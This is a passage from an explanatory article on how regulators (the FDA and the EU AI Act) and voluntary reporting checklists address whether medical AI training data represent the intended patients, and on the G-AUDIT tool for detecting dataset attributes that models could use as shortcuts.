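Regulators could require companies to show that their data match the patients they intend to serve. In the United States, the FDA's guidance consists of recommendations. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that call for data that represent the intended patients and for test sets independent of the training data.

In more detailed draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe where their training and test data came from, explain how well these data represent the intended patients, and report performance for relevant groups. Under guidance from December 2024, a company can agree on a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance, including retraining and changes that differ between hospitals. A company could use such a plan to fine-tune a model locally without a new application each time. None of these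 documents sets a minimum number of patients or hospitals for all devices.

The European Union has put similar expectations into law. Article 10 of its AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect where and how people will use the system. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an independent body, as most diagnostic AI does. The article also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which could help with one of the gaps in European datasets.

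The Act as passed in 2024 applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

"Sufficiently representative" will be hard to enforce without a numerical threshold. A company could nominally meet the requirement with 50 patients from a minority group, but a sensitivity estimate from the few who had the disease would be almost meaningless. Article 10 also concerns the data, so a model trained on a compliant dataset can still fail at a particular hospital. Advocates of repeated local validation consider it essential to test a tool on a hospital's own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that American health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing so.

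### What researchers and companies disclose

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models, meant to show readers what data a model is based on. Researchers who follow it describe where and when they collected their data, justify the number of patients, and report performance for important groups and, where possible, for each hospital. Wong and colleagues followed it in their sepsis study, which is partly why readers can see how much the results differed between sites.

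STANDING Together, also from 2024, addresses an earlier stage, the datasets themselves. Under its 29 recommendations, dataset creators should document whom a dataset includes, whom it leaves out and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Developers who use the dataset should then identify the groups most at risk of harm and test the model on them. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary, and they give readers more information about a model but do not broaden its data.

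Companies disclose much less than this. The FDA's public documents on most cleared AI devices give neither study locations nor patient demographics. Research papers on products in use have similar gaps. Chen, Li and Lin excluded two thirds of the relevant papers for missing information, and only 83 of the 171 they kept reported how many patients were men and how many were women.

Post-launch results are rarer still. Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large post-launch study of any approved eye AI, although the FDA had cleared the first such product in 2018. They recommend that companies regularly publish such results, despite the cost.

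### Checking a dataset before training

Documentation can reveal that a group is missing from a dataset, but not which details a model might use as a shortcut. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed G-AUDIT, a tool that examines a dataset for such details before anyone trains a medical model on it (The Jerusalem Post, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, 2026).

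The tool scores each recorded attribute, such as the hospital, the camera or the patient's sex, on two properties. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how easily a program can recover the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is dangerous when both are high. In the pneumonia experiment at NIH and Mount Sinai, for example, the hospital was both useful and detectable. If pneumonia rates had been the same at both sites, the hospital would have been just as detectable but no use for predicting the disease.

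In a collection of medical images, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and year of collection. A check limited to patient characteristics such as age, sex and race would have missed all three. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, medical specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

Such differences can easily arise when clinics collect images in different ways. Mathias Unberath, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, gives the example of a dataset that combines photographs from a skin cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often places a ruler next to a growth to measure it. A model could learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, then fail on photographs that patients take with their phones.

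G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded, so it cannot score rulers if nobody noted which photographs contain one. A high score means that a model could learn a shortcut from the attribute, not that it has learned one. Low scores do not rule out a missing population. A dataset from a single clinic with one camera could easily get low scores for clinic and camera, because an attribute that never varies cannot predict the label, and a model trained on it might still fail on patients from elsewhere.
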